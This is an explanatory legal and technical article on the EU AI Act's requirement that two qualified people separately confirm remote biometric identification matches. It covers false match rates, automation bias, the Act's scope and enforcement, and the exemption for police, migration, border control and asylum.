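# Two-person verification of remote biometric matches under the EU AI Act, compared with military two-person rules

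## Remote biometric identification, automation bias and the two-person rule

Remote biometric identification means identifying people, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces, voices or other biometric data with a reference database. Police forces use it to look for wanted people in a crowd and to identify people in recorded footage. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, forbids organisations using such a system from acting on a result until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

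Armed forces had two-person rules long before the AI Act. The best known forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. The AI Act's rule for checking biometric matches is similar, but it guards against a different danger, and the second person helps in a different way.

### How a search produces a match

The AI Act defines remote biometric identification systems by their function, regardless of the technology they use. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the term, distinguishes them from systems for biometric verification, a one-to-one comparison to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. The Act excludes verification systems from the definition because they are likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights, whereas remote identification can process the data of large numbers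 of people who never agreed to take part. The recital also distinguishes "real-time" systems, which capture and compare faces with no significant delay, from "post" systems, which search footage or pictures recorded earlier.

The Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in London is a well-documented example of a real-time search, though the AI Act does not bind British police. The High Court (2026) described the steps when it ruled on a challenge to this use. A movable camera in a public place captures the faces of people walking by, and software turns each face into a set of numbers called a template. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose as examples of the characteristics involved. However, current systems mostly learn from training images which numbers tell faces apart, and few of those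 numbers correspond to a feature a person could name.

The software then compares the template with those of everyone on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Each comparison produces a score for how similar the two faces are, and the police set a threshold score in advance. If no score reaches the threshold, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data and blurs the face in the pictures that officers see. If one does, the system alerts officers, who look at the two images and decide what to do.

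A match means that the software's similarity score for two images passed a threshold. The officer still has to judge whether the images show the same person.

Searches of recorded images often return a list of similar faces. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes two settings for these searches: how many of the closest faces the system returns, and how similar a face must be to be listed (the threshold). An accurate system should return the picture of the person in the submitted image, preferably at the top of the list, if that person is in the database. Otherwise, no face should score above the threshold.

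Some users switch the threshold off. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and a search with a positive threshold "identification". With the threshold at zero, the system fills the candidate list however poor the resemblance, even if the person sought is not in the database. A reviewer, meaning anyone who checks a match before somebody acts on it, then has to choose among the candidates or reject them all, whereas an officer who receives a single live alert has to confirm or reject one suggested match.

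### False matches and missed matches

A search can produce a false match, which names the wrong person, or it can miss a person who is in the database. A stricter match threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

Moving the match threshold only changes which mistake the police make more often, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a wanted man scores 0.70 against his watchlist picture when he faces the camera and 0.62 when he looks down at his phone, and a stranger who resembles him scores 0.65. With the threshold at 0.68, the system doesn't flag the stranger, but it misses the wanted man when he looks down. At 0.60, it flags the man both times, but also the stranger. No setting gets all three cases right, because the stranger's score lies between the man's two scores. Better cameras and software reduce the number of such overlaps.

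Testers measure the two errors separately. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people absent from the database that return somebody at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them. Raising the threshold moves the first rate towards 0 and the second towards 1, according to the volume of NIST's tests on demographic differences. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without its threshold. In the tests that the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes, NIST accounts for this by setting each algorithm's threshold to hold the false positive rate to 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 searches, and then comparing how many people the algorithms miss.

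The risk of a false match also grows with the size of the database. In one experiment, NIST used the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 on pairs of mugshots of different people, or about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. This is a small risk for a door lock that compares one visitor with one stored face. But if a camera compares each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and those comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match per person is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000, or about 26%. Real comparisons are not quite independent, and anyone searching a large database would set a stricter threshold. Still, a threshold that is fine for biometric verification can produce far too many false matches when used for identification.

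A strict threshold can make false matches very rare in live use. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. Officers arrested none of the ten people, did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force's later *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for the year 2025, again from more than three million faces. Both counts are the force's own. College of Policing guidance for British forces treats public NIST results as a starting point and says a force will usually learn more by measuring its own algorithm on realistic operational data.

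Errors may affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, and ten cases are indeed too few to settle the question. An earlier NPL test of the force's system provides firmer evidence that the threshold affects this imbalance. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false matches rose at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that significantly more of them affected Black people.

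Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes police use of facial recognition, objected in 2023 that the Metropolitan Police calculated its error rate by dividing false matches by all the faces its cameras saw. Almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist or triggers an alert, so this rate is tiny even if most alerts are wrong. The group preferred to divide by the number of alerts. By that measure, about nine in ten of South Wales Police's alerts up to May 2023 were wrong (2,825 of 3,140).

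The share of alerts that are false matters most to a reviewer, who sees only alerts. The recent London figures are also good on this measure. The deployments that produced 10 false alerts also led to 962 arrests, and if nearly all of those arrests began with an alert, at most about one alert in a hundred was false. At that rate, a reviewer who approved every alert without looking would be right about 99 times in 100, and so would have less reason to learn to doubt alerts than a reviewer who found nine in ten to be wrong.

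### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output when making decisions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls its two forms commission errors and omission errors. People make commission errors when they follow a machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

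Skitka measured both in a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who worked without an aid throughout. On six other events, the aid's recommendations contradicted the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

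The students who used the aid guessed that it was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. They followed it despite underrating it, so excessive trust does not explain this result. This suggests that warning reviewers about false matches will not be enough. Students with the aid also responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (about 89 of 100, against 84), so the experiment does not show that people should do without the aid.

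It is uncertain how far this carries over to face matches. The joystick task demanded constant attention, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links complacency about machines to conditions in which several tasks compete for the same person's attention. A reviewer at a quiet desk may therefore do better than the students did, but an officer next to a camera van in a busy street may not. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that both experts and beginners became complacent, and that simple practice did not prevent it. The students' task was easier in one respect, because they could check a gauge that they knew to be correct, while a reviewer of faces can only compare two pictures by eye.

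With a biometric system, a commission error means approving a false match. The press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes how, near London Bridge in February 2024, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was, and they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. This may or may not have been automation bias, since brothers often look alike and an officer holding a paper photograph could have made the same mistake.

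An officer would make an omission error by letting a wanted man walk past because no alert appeared. A rule about confirming matches can catch only false matches, because missed matches never reach the people checking, however many there are. In the London system, the police also could not look for missed matches afterwards, because the software deletes the biometric data of everyone it does not match.

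### Two jobs for a second person

The two-person rule is the military requirement that at least two authorized people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act, be present for an operation. US manuals call it the two-person concept. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) gives its purpose as minimizing and detecting opportunities for "a lone individual" to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon. An earlier version from 2013, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, was stronger, stating that the rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual could not do so. Under the current instruction, personnel must report a violation as soon as they find that someone alone in a restricted area had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened to it.

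Computer security has a similar rule called dual authorization. NIST's glossary entry *dual authorization* requires at least two authorized people to be present and to act, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures, as the Air Force also requires. NIST is concerned about insiders who abuse their access. Its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, recommends that organisations rotate the duty among staff to prevent collusion, and that they consider the risk of requiring two approvals when an emergency calls for an immediate response.

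In a two-person check, two people each judge whether an output is correct. The main danger here is an honest mistake, and there is little risk of collusion.

If a safe needs two keys and one keyholder stays at home, the safe stays shut, so the rule works without anyone exercising judgement. By contrast, a second reviewer who glances at a face match and signs off on a colleague's decision adds no protection. The check works only if the second reviewer looks properly and sees something the first one missed.

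Many procedures do both jobs. The Air Force wants its second person to spot incorrect acts as well as unauthorized ones. NIST's guidance on changes to computer systems, as given in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two people skilled enough to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. In both settings, the second person can compare the act with a written procedure or an approved change. But a reviewer of a face match has no such document, because the search is run to identify someone whom nobody involved can name.

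Article 14(5) has the form of dual authorization, since nobody may act on a match until two people have each confirmed it. This would make it much harder for a lone officer to use a doubtful match as a pretext. It would have done much less for Shaun Thompson if two honest officers had compared his face with his brother's picture and both mistaken him for his brother. To protect people in his position, the rule has to work as a two-person check, which depends on how often a second reviewer, looking at the same two images and the same alert, rejects a false match that the first reviewer accepted.

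## What Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, and Article 14(5) adds a stricter requirement for remote biometric identification. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight measures for these systems must ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification unless it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

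The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The provider is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. "Verified" here refers to a person checking a match, not to biometric verification.

### Which systems need two reviewers

Article 14(5) covers the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what does and does not count as remote biometric identification.

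Face recognition is the usual example of remote biometric identification, but the Commission also includes systems that recognise people by voice, gait or typing rhythm. The reference database can belong to a private company, and the camera can be on private land. The Commission's examples include software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Read literally, Article 14(5) would require two people to confirm a match to a politician's face before archive staff used it to caption a clip, although a wrong caption does far less harm than a wrongful arrest.

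The provider of an archive tool might be able to avoid this under Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people do not qualify, and a provider cannot make a system qualify just by adding a human reviewer.

Many borderline cases depend on whether people are actively involved. In the Commission's view, they must take part, for instance by consciously presenting themselves to a sensor, and telling them that a system is running is not enough. Surveillance cameras on the walls of a metro station therefore count as remote, while a gate that reads biometric tickets does not.

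The same test produces an odd result in police stations. If officers photograph a suspect in custody and search a database with the picture, the Commission does not consider the search remote, because the suspect takes part in the procedure. A search of the same database with a CCTV image of the same suspect is remote, so only that search falls under Article 14(5). A posed photograph should give fewer false matches than a CCTV image, but either search can return the wrong person.

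### What has to wait for the reviewers

The phrase "no action or decision" in Article 14(5) includes steps that don't change a person's legal position. On this wording, a deployer must wait for both reviewers before it writes to the person, sends a steward over to him or passes his name to somebody else. Article 26(10) contains a narrower ban, under which police who search recorded images may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

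The two-person requirement applies whatever the purpose of the action. If a theme park searched its cameras for a lost child and got a match near the exit, staff would have to wait for a second reviewer before acting on it, even though walking over to look would harm nobody and waiting might harm the child.

Some steps have to be allowed before two people have confirmed a match, since a reviewer cannot check it without opening it and perhaps fetching the original footage. It is less clear whether an operator may follow the matched person from camera to camera while a colleague examines the match. The operator would be acting on the match without helping to check it, which the rule seems to forbid. But if the operator loses sight of the person, a later confirmation may be useless.

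Both reviewers must confirm the identification, but they do not have to agree on what to do about it. Once they confirm that the man in the footage is a particular ticket holder, a manager can decide alone to ban him. In this respect the rule is weaker than forms of dual authorization that require two people to approve the action.

"Natural persons" are human beings, so a second face recognition program cannot serve as the second reviewer. Article 14 does not define "competence, training and authority", or set a minimum score on a face-matching test or a minimum number of training hours. Authority is perhaps the easiest of these terms to interpret, because Article 14(4)(d) requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output. A junior guard who would get into trouble for rejecting a match that his supervisor had accepted probably lacks that authority, even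 if his job description grants it.

### How the duty reaches the deployer

Strictly speaking, Article 14(5) regulates the oversight measures that come with the system, which are the provider's responsibility. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

For example, a provider might program the software to hide a person's name until two people have confirmed the match from separate accounts. Or it might state in the instructions for use that the deployer must have two trained people check every match. The Act accepts either approach, although a busy deployer could ignore the instructions more easily than bypass the software.

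Article 26 passes the duty to the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's measures. If the instructions call for two reviewers and a deployer uses only one, the deployer breaches Article 26.

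The legal position is less clear if the provider leaves the two-person check out of both the software and the instructions. The provider has then failed to meet Article 14, but the deployer has followed the instructions it received. The words "no action or decision is taken by the deployer" arguably bind the deployer anyway, but they describe what the provider's measures must achieve, and Article 26 does not itself mention a second reviewer.

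An organisation that builds a system for its own use can be both provider and deployer, and so can a customer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A security firm that used a general-purpose tool to identify people in its recordings could therefore have to design the two-person check as well as carry it out.

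### Logs and fines

The Act requires remote biometric identification systems to keep a record of who checked each match. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum that the system's automatic logs must be able to record:

- the start and end of each use of the system
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data, such as a face image, that led to a match
- the identity of the people who checked the result under Article 14(5)

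Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

An inspector could learn from these records that two named people took part in checking a match. The minimum list does not include what each person decided, when, or what was on their screen, though providers may log more. With only the minimum records, an inspector could not tell whether the second reviewer spent five minutes or two seconds on the images, or how often second reviewers reject matches that first reviewers accept.

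Under Article 99 of the Act, providers that breach their obligations and deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for the previous year, whichever is higher. A football club with a turnover of €800 million could therefore be fined up to €24 million. The maximum for AI practices that the Act bans is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

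The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lowered the maximum for these fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Their maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million for a breach of Article 26, instead of €15 million under the general rule.

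### Recital 73 and the meaning of "separately"

The recitals at the start of an EU law explain its articles and help courts interpret them, but do not create obligations of their own. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* explains Article 14(5) and suggests a light procedure. The two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system to record the separate checks automatically in its logs.

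Since the operator can be one of the two reviewers, an organisation whose operator already checks every match needs only one more. The second reviewer can work for another company, so a small deployer might send its matches to an outside firm. However, the recital does not require the second reviewer to be independent of the first reviewer's employer.

In view of the article itself, the recital's remark about logs is better read as letting the log serve as the record of two checks that really took place, without a separate form or report. The recital mentions "separate verifications" first and then how to record them. A more lenient reading is that the law requires only two clicks in the log, but then a click by someone who never looked at the images would count as a verification.

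It is unclear how separate the two checks must be. The word "separately" presumably has some effect, because the article would require two people even without it. It seems at least to rule out a single joint decision, such as two colleagues discussing a match and entering one answer. It might also require that the second reviewer not know what the first decided. A provider could defend this stricter reading by arguing that someone who has seen a colleague's answer may simply adopt it. But neither the article nor the recital mentions hiding the answer, and the recital's warning about burden gives some support to the looser reading.

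Article 14(5) also does not require the second reviewer to see different evidence from the first, such as another image, the original footage or a different list of candidates. Two people could sit down in turn at the same screen, with the same pair of images and the same similarity score, and each reach a separate decision. A provider could therefore claim that its system complies even if a misleading camera angle would fool both reviewers in the same way.

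Article 14(5) also does not say whether one reviewer's rejection of a match is final. If one reviewer confirms a match and the other rejects it, the deployer must not act on the match, because at least two people must confirm it. But the deployer might ask a third person, and if that person confirms the match, two people will have separately confirmed it.

This choice makes a considerable difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones, and that their errors are independent. If the first two reviewers must agree, they confirm 4% of false matches and 81% of true ones. If a third reviewer settles every disagreement, those figures rise to 10.4% and 97.2%. The third reviewer therefore recovers most of the true matches that two reviewers would miss, but more than doubles the number of false matches confirmed.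 If the deployer could keep asking reviewers until two had confirmed the match, almost any false match would eventually be confirmed.

### A stadium searches its footage

One of the European Commission's examples of remote biometric identification is a stadium with cameras in its walls and ceilings. After an incident during a match, the operator compares faces from the footage with a biometric database to identify the offenders.

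Suppose a spectator throws a flare and the club, which runs its own security, wants to identify him. An employee uses a still from the footage to search a database of season-ticket holders' photographs, and the system returns one name. The employee compares the two pictures and confirms the match, which counts as one of the two checks. A second trained person, perhaps the club's safety officer or a reviewer at an outside firm, must then do the same. The club may not use the match to suspend the man's ticket, write to him or give his name to the police until both people have confirmed it.

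The log should now contain the time of the search, the database, the still and both reviewers' names. If the safety officer thinks it is a different man, the club may not act on the match. It could still look for other evidence and act on that, such as a ticket record showing who had the seat or a steward who recognised him. It is less clear whether the club may act on the ticket record if it would never have looked up the seat without the match, because the action would then depend partly on an identification that one reviewer had rejected.

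Even with two reviewers, the club would need a basis in data protection law for keeping and searching its supporters' facial data. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's inclusion on the high-risk list does not mean that other EU or national law permits its use. If the police rather than the club used the system, national law might have lifted the requirement for a second reviewer.

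Now suppose the club bans the man and puts a camera at the entrance to catch him and other banned supporters. The Commission does not treat this as remote, because people actively step in front of the system to get in. Article 14(5) would not apply, and a steward could turn someone away based on an alert that nobody had checked.

A false match at the gate harms the supporter, who misses the game and may have to argue with a steward in front of a queue. There is still a case for treating it differently from a false match in the club's footage, because the man at the gate can show his identity card and point out the mistake, while someone wrongly picked out of footage may not hear of it until a letter arrives. The Commission gives a different reason, which is that the supporter at the gate participates in the check. But someone who walks up to a turnstile has agreed to enter a stadium, which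 is not obviously the same as agreeing to be checked against a blacklist.

The Commission's other examples make it harder to tell which systems count as remote. At an automated border gate, a traveller also steps in front of a camera, and comparing his face with his passport picture is only biometric verification. If the system compares his face with a criminal database at the same time, the Commission calls it remote biometric identification. The two examples could be reconciled if the traveller presents himself only for the passport check, but then a supporter who expects only a ticket check would not be actively involved in a search of the blacklist either. A club that mounted its cameras above the stands to look for banned supporters during the game would probably need two reviewers, because the Commission regards similar cameras in metro stations as remote.

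### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) addresses automation bias by name and applies to all high-risk systems. It requires only that providers supply a system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", remain aware of the bias. Nobody has to show that those people rely on the system any less. Skitka's experiment suggests that a warning in the manual would not be enough, though a provider might think it was.

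*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for placing this duty on providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. Providers design the screen and write the instructions, but research also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability for decisions, which depend largely on the deployer. At the stadium, the provider can decide whether reviewers see a similarity score, while the club decides whether they also have to watch thirty cameras and answer a radio.

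Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that Article 26(2) implies a corresponding duty for deployers, because the training and support that overseers need should depend on the risks that Article 14 identifies. They also fear that providers will treat their own obligation as a mere duty to notify, and argue that providers' measures must work because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

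Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because a careful reviewer can also mistake one face for another. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps of past decisions for signs of inattention. The logs the Act requires at minimum for remote biometric identification would help little with this, because they need not record when each reviewer decided.

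The two-person requirement is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether the log contains two names. It also protects people even if neither reviewer has heard of automation bias, provided that at least one of them checks the match properly. But two names do not prove that either reviewer did so, and Article 14(5) does not require deployers to measure how often their reviewers approve false matches. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on all high-risk systems.

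They also warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject correct outputs too readily. Article 14(5) also makes rejection more likely, because two people must accept a match but one can block it, at least until the deployer asks someone else. This protects the supporter whom the system wrongly names, but it also makes a correct match for the lost child in the theme park more likely to be rejected.

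### When the rule takes effect

Article 14(5) does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that assess compliance. The consolidated version of Article 14 from July 2026 shows no changes to its wording.

Most systems already on the market or in service by 2 December 2027 will fall under the new requirements only if their design changes significantly from then on. A private stadium that installs face recognition in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it with a single reviewer indefinitely. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

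European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and as not specific to any sector. Such a general standard may leave much of the detail of face matching to providers, and its focus on those organisations does little to address Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint about deployers. A companion draft on logging went to national standards bodies in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

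The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk, including the stadium examples, are also still a draft. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 June 2026 and that the final version should appear before the requirements take effect. The guidelines will not be binding, though market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on deployers' other obligations, including human oversight. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission's guidance to cover both Article 14 and Article 26, so the Commission could use it to explain what "separately" means and what a deployer should do when the provider's instructions do not mention a second reviewer.

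## The exemption for police, migration, border control and asylum

Under the second subparagraph of Article 14(5), the two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where "Union or national law considers" it disproportionate. Until a law lifts the requirement, a police force needs two reviewers, as a private organisation does.

### Who can lift the requirement

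Since only a law can lift the requirement, a police force cannot exempt itself by allowing a single reviewer in its operating manual. The Act does not specify what form the law must take. The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing also refers to national law. Under its recitals, such a law need not be an act of parliament, as long as the country's constitution allows a lesser instrument and people can foresee its effects. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the interior minister, who is in charge of the police, might be able to exempt them by decree.

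A statute might also delegate the decision by letting each police chief use one reviewer whenever he thought a second would be disproportionate. This fits the wording badly, because the chief would be judging proportionality, not the law. A government could reply that the statute sets the general rule on proportionality and the chief only applies it. That reply is more convincing if the statute gives criteria, such as an immediate danger to life.

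Older laws raise a different problem, because the legislatures that passed them cannot have considered a two-person requirement that did not yet exist. If a law from 2015 requires one trained officer to check each match, the police might still argue that the legislature has already decided that one is enough. A cautious police force would want a law that mentions the two-person requirement, or at least one passed with it in mind.

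The word "disproportionate" limits what a legislature can do, because courts can ask whether the burden of a second reviewer outweighs the protection. An exemption for live alerts, when the person may be gone within a minute, would be easier to defend than one for all police searches, because a detective searching month-old footage can usually wait for a colleague. However, Article 14(5) does not require the legislature to give reasons, set an end date or notify the European Commission, whereas a country that allows live recognition by police under Article 5 must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them.

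The exemption depends on the purpose of the search, not on who runs it. The Act's definition of law enforcement, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers work done by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". A private laboratory that searches footage for the police could therefore be exempt, but a shop that searches its own footage for thieves and reports them could not.

If a law lifts the requirement, one person still reviews the match in most cases, because the Act's general rules on human oversight continue to apply. The records may be less complete, though, because the minimum log for these systems identifies the people who verified a match "as referred to in Article 14(5)". A provider could argue that the log need not name anyone when that verification is not required.

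A provider that sells the same software to police in several countries may need it to require two reviewers in one country and one in another. The simplest solution is to let customers choose the number, but then a police force in a country with no exemption could switch off the second check by mistake or for convenience.

### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal required two people to verify every match and made no exception for police. Governments negotiated changes in the Council of the European Union, where the country holding the rotating presidency drafts compromise texts.

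The Council's first change made the two-person rule stricter. The French Presidency's draft of January 2022, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added the word "separately" to make human oversight of biometric identification effective. The draft still applied to the police in full.

The second draft from the Czech Presidency, which took over in July 2022, did the same. Governments had until 2 September to comment. A set of comments that appears to be Italy's, in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), proposes special rules for insurers and objects to a fixed minimum period for keeping logs, but includes no comment on Article 14(5).

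The exemption must have appeared soon afterwards. In the note to its fourth draft, dated 19 October 2022, the Czech Presidency told the Council of the European Union that it had extended the exemption from the "4-eyes principle" to "law enforcement and immigration authorities". This implies that the third draft, from September, already had a narrower exemption. The fourth draft lists law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so by elimination the earlier exemption probably covered border control and perhaps asylum.

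The Presidency did not explain the extension. It had asked governments to write in about the points that mattered most to them and had also spoken to them individually, so the request may have come in writing or in one of those conversations. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported the change at the time, but overstated the principle by describing it as two people verifying "high-risk decisions". The rule concerns only biometric identification.

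The version that went to ministers kept the October wording of the exemption. Member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it as their negotiating position on 6 December. The accompanying note to the Council of the European Union justifies all the changes for police together, citing the "particular specificities" of law enforcement, the need for flexibility and the confidentiality of operational data. Confidentiality cannot be the reason for this exemption, because a second officer from the same force could see the match without revealing it to anyone outside. That leaves flexibility, which the note does not explain further.

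Governments had asked for more freedom in security matters from the start. In comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), France proposed stating that the law was not meant to stop security forces from adapting their AI tools to those of criminals. Belgium wanted to balance general rules against the needs of particular sectors, such as law enforcement. Neither country mentioned a second reviewer in these general requests, which came a year before the exemption appeared.

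The European Parliament's position of June 2023 contained no exemption and added a requirement that the two people verifying a match have the necessary competence, training and authority. The final Act combines the Parliament's wording on competence with the Council's exemption. The only reason Recital 73 gives for the exemption is the "specificities" of the four fields.

The Council's fourth draft had also exempted these authorities' systems from registration in the EU's database of high-risk AI. The final Act kept the two-person exemption almost word for word, but it requires providers and authorities to register the systems in a section of the database closed to the public.

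### What still binds an exempt police force

An exempt police force must still follow other rules, which differ for live and recorded images. For live use in public places, Article 5 starts with a ban. Police may use live recognition only if national law allows it and only for three purposes, which Prighter reproduces:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
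- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a suspect in a serious crime on the Act's list, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years

Each use needs express and specific permission from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case, the police may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results.

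Article 26(10) governs searches of recorded images. Police who look for someone already suspected or convicted of an offence must get permission from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person. They must document each use in the police file and report every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, leaving out sensitive operational data.

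Article 26(10) exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect from its permission requirement if the police base the search on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This covers the common case in which a camera records a robbery and detectives want to identify the robber. A false match is particularly dangerous here because it can make a suspect of someone the police had no other reason to investigate.

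Even where permission is necessary, it serves a different purpose from a second review. The judge usually decides before there is any match, based on the reasons for searching. The judge can stop a pointless or intrusive search, but cannot tell whether the system later returns the right person.

The closest substitute for the second reviewer is a rule, covering both live and recorded searches, that forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. One officer who properly compares the pictures may be enough to satisfy this rule, although the two-person requirement is based on the assumption that one person is not enough. The rule is also narrower than Article 14(5) and would probably let an officer approach someone and ask their name based on the match alone.

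Police must also follow the 2016 data protection directive, which allows them to process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The directive also restricts fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects, though national law can permit them if the person has at least a right to human intervention. Where Article 26(10) applies, the AI Act is stricter because national law cannot permit a decision based solely on the match.

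### Border and asylum authorities

Fewer of these backup rules apply to migration and asylum authorities. Article 5 and most of Article 26(10) concern law enforcement, so they do not protect someone whom an immigration office wrongly identifies in an ordinary case. The EU's general data protection law still requires a legal basis and restricts fully automated decisions, but it does not require a court's permission for each search.

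Border posts are also outside the ban on live recognition. Article 5 covers only publicly accessible spaces, and both the second Czech draft and the final Act state that these do not include prisons or border control areas. France had asked for the prison exclusion in 2021. Under Article 5, police therefore need a national law and a court's permission to use a live recognition camera on a town square, but not above the queue for passport control.

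The table shows which of these safeguards remain once a law has lifted the two-person requirement.

| Use | Permission required by the AI Act | Does the AI Act forbid adverse decisions based solely on the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Live search by police in a public place | Yes, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Yes |
| Police search of recorded images for a known suspect or convicted person | Yes, beforehand or within 48 hours | Yes |
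| Police search of recorded images to identify an unknown suspect | No, if based on facts directly linked to the offence | Yes |
| Search for migration or asylum purposes outside a criminal investigation | No | No, but general data protection law restricts fully automated decisions |

Many identity checks at borders fall outside Article 14(5) regardless of the exemption, because they are not remote. When the Czech Presidency restored the word "remote" to the definition in October 2022, it gave fingerprint identification as an example of what the term should exclude. An asylum seeker who places his fingers on a scanner takes an active part in the search, so the check is not remote.

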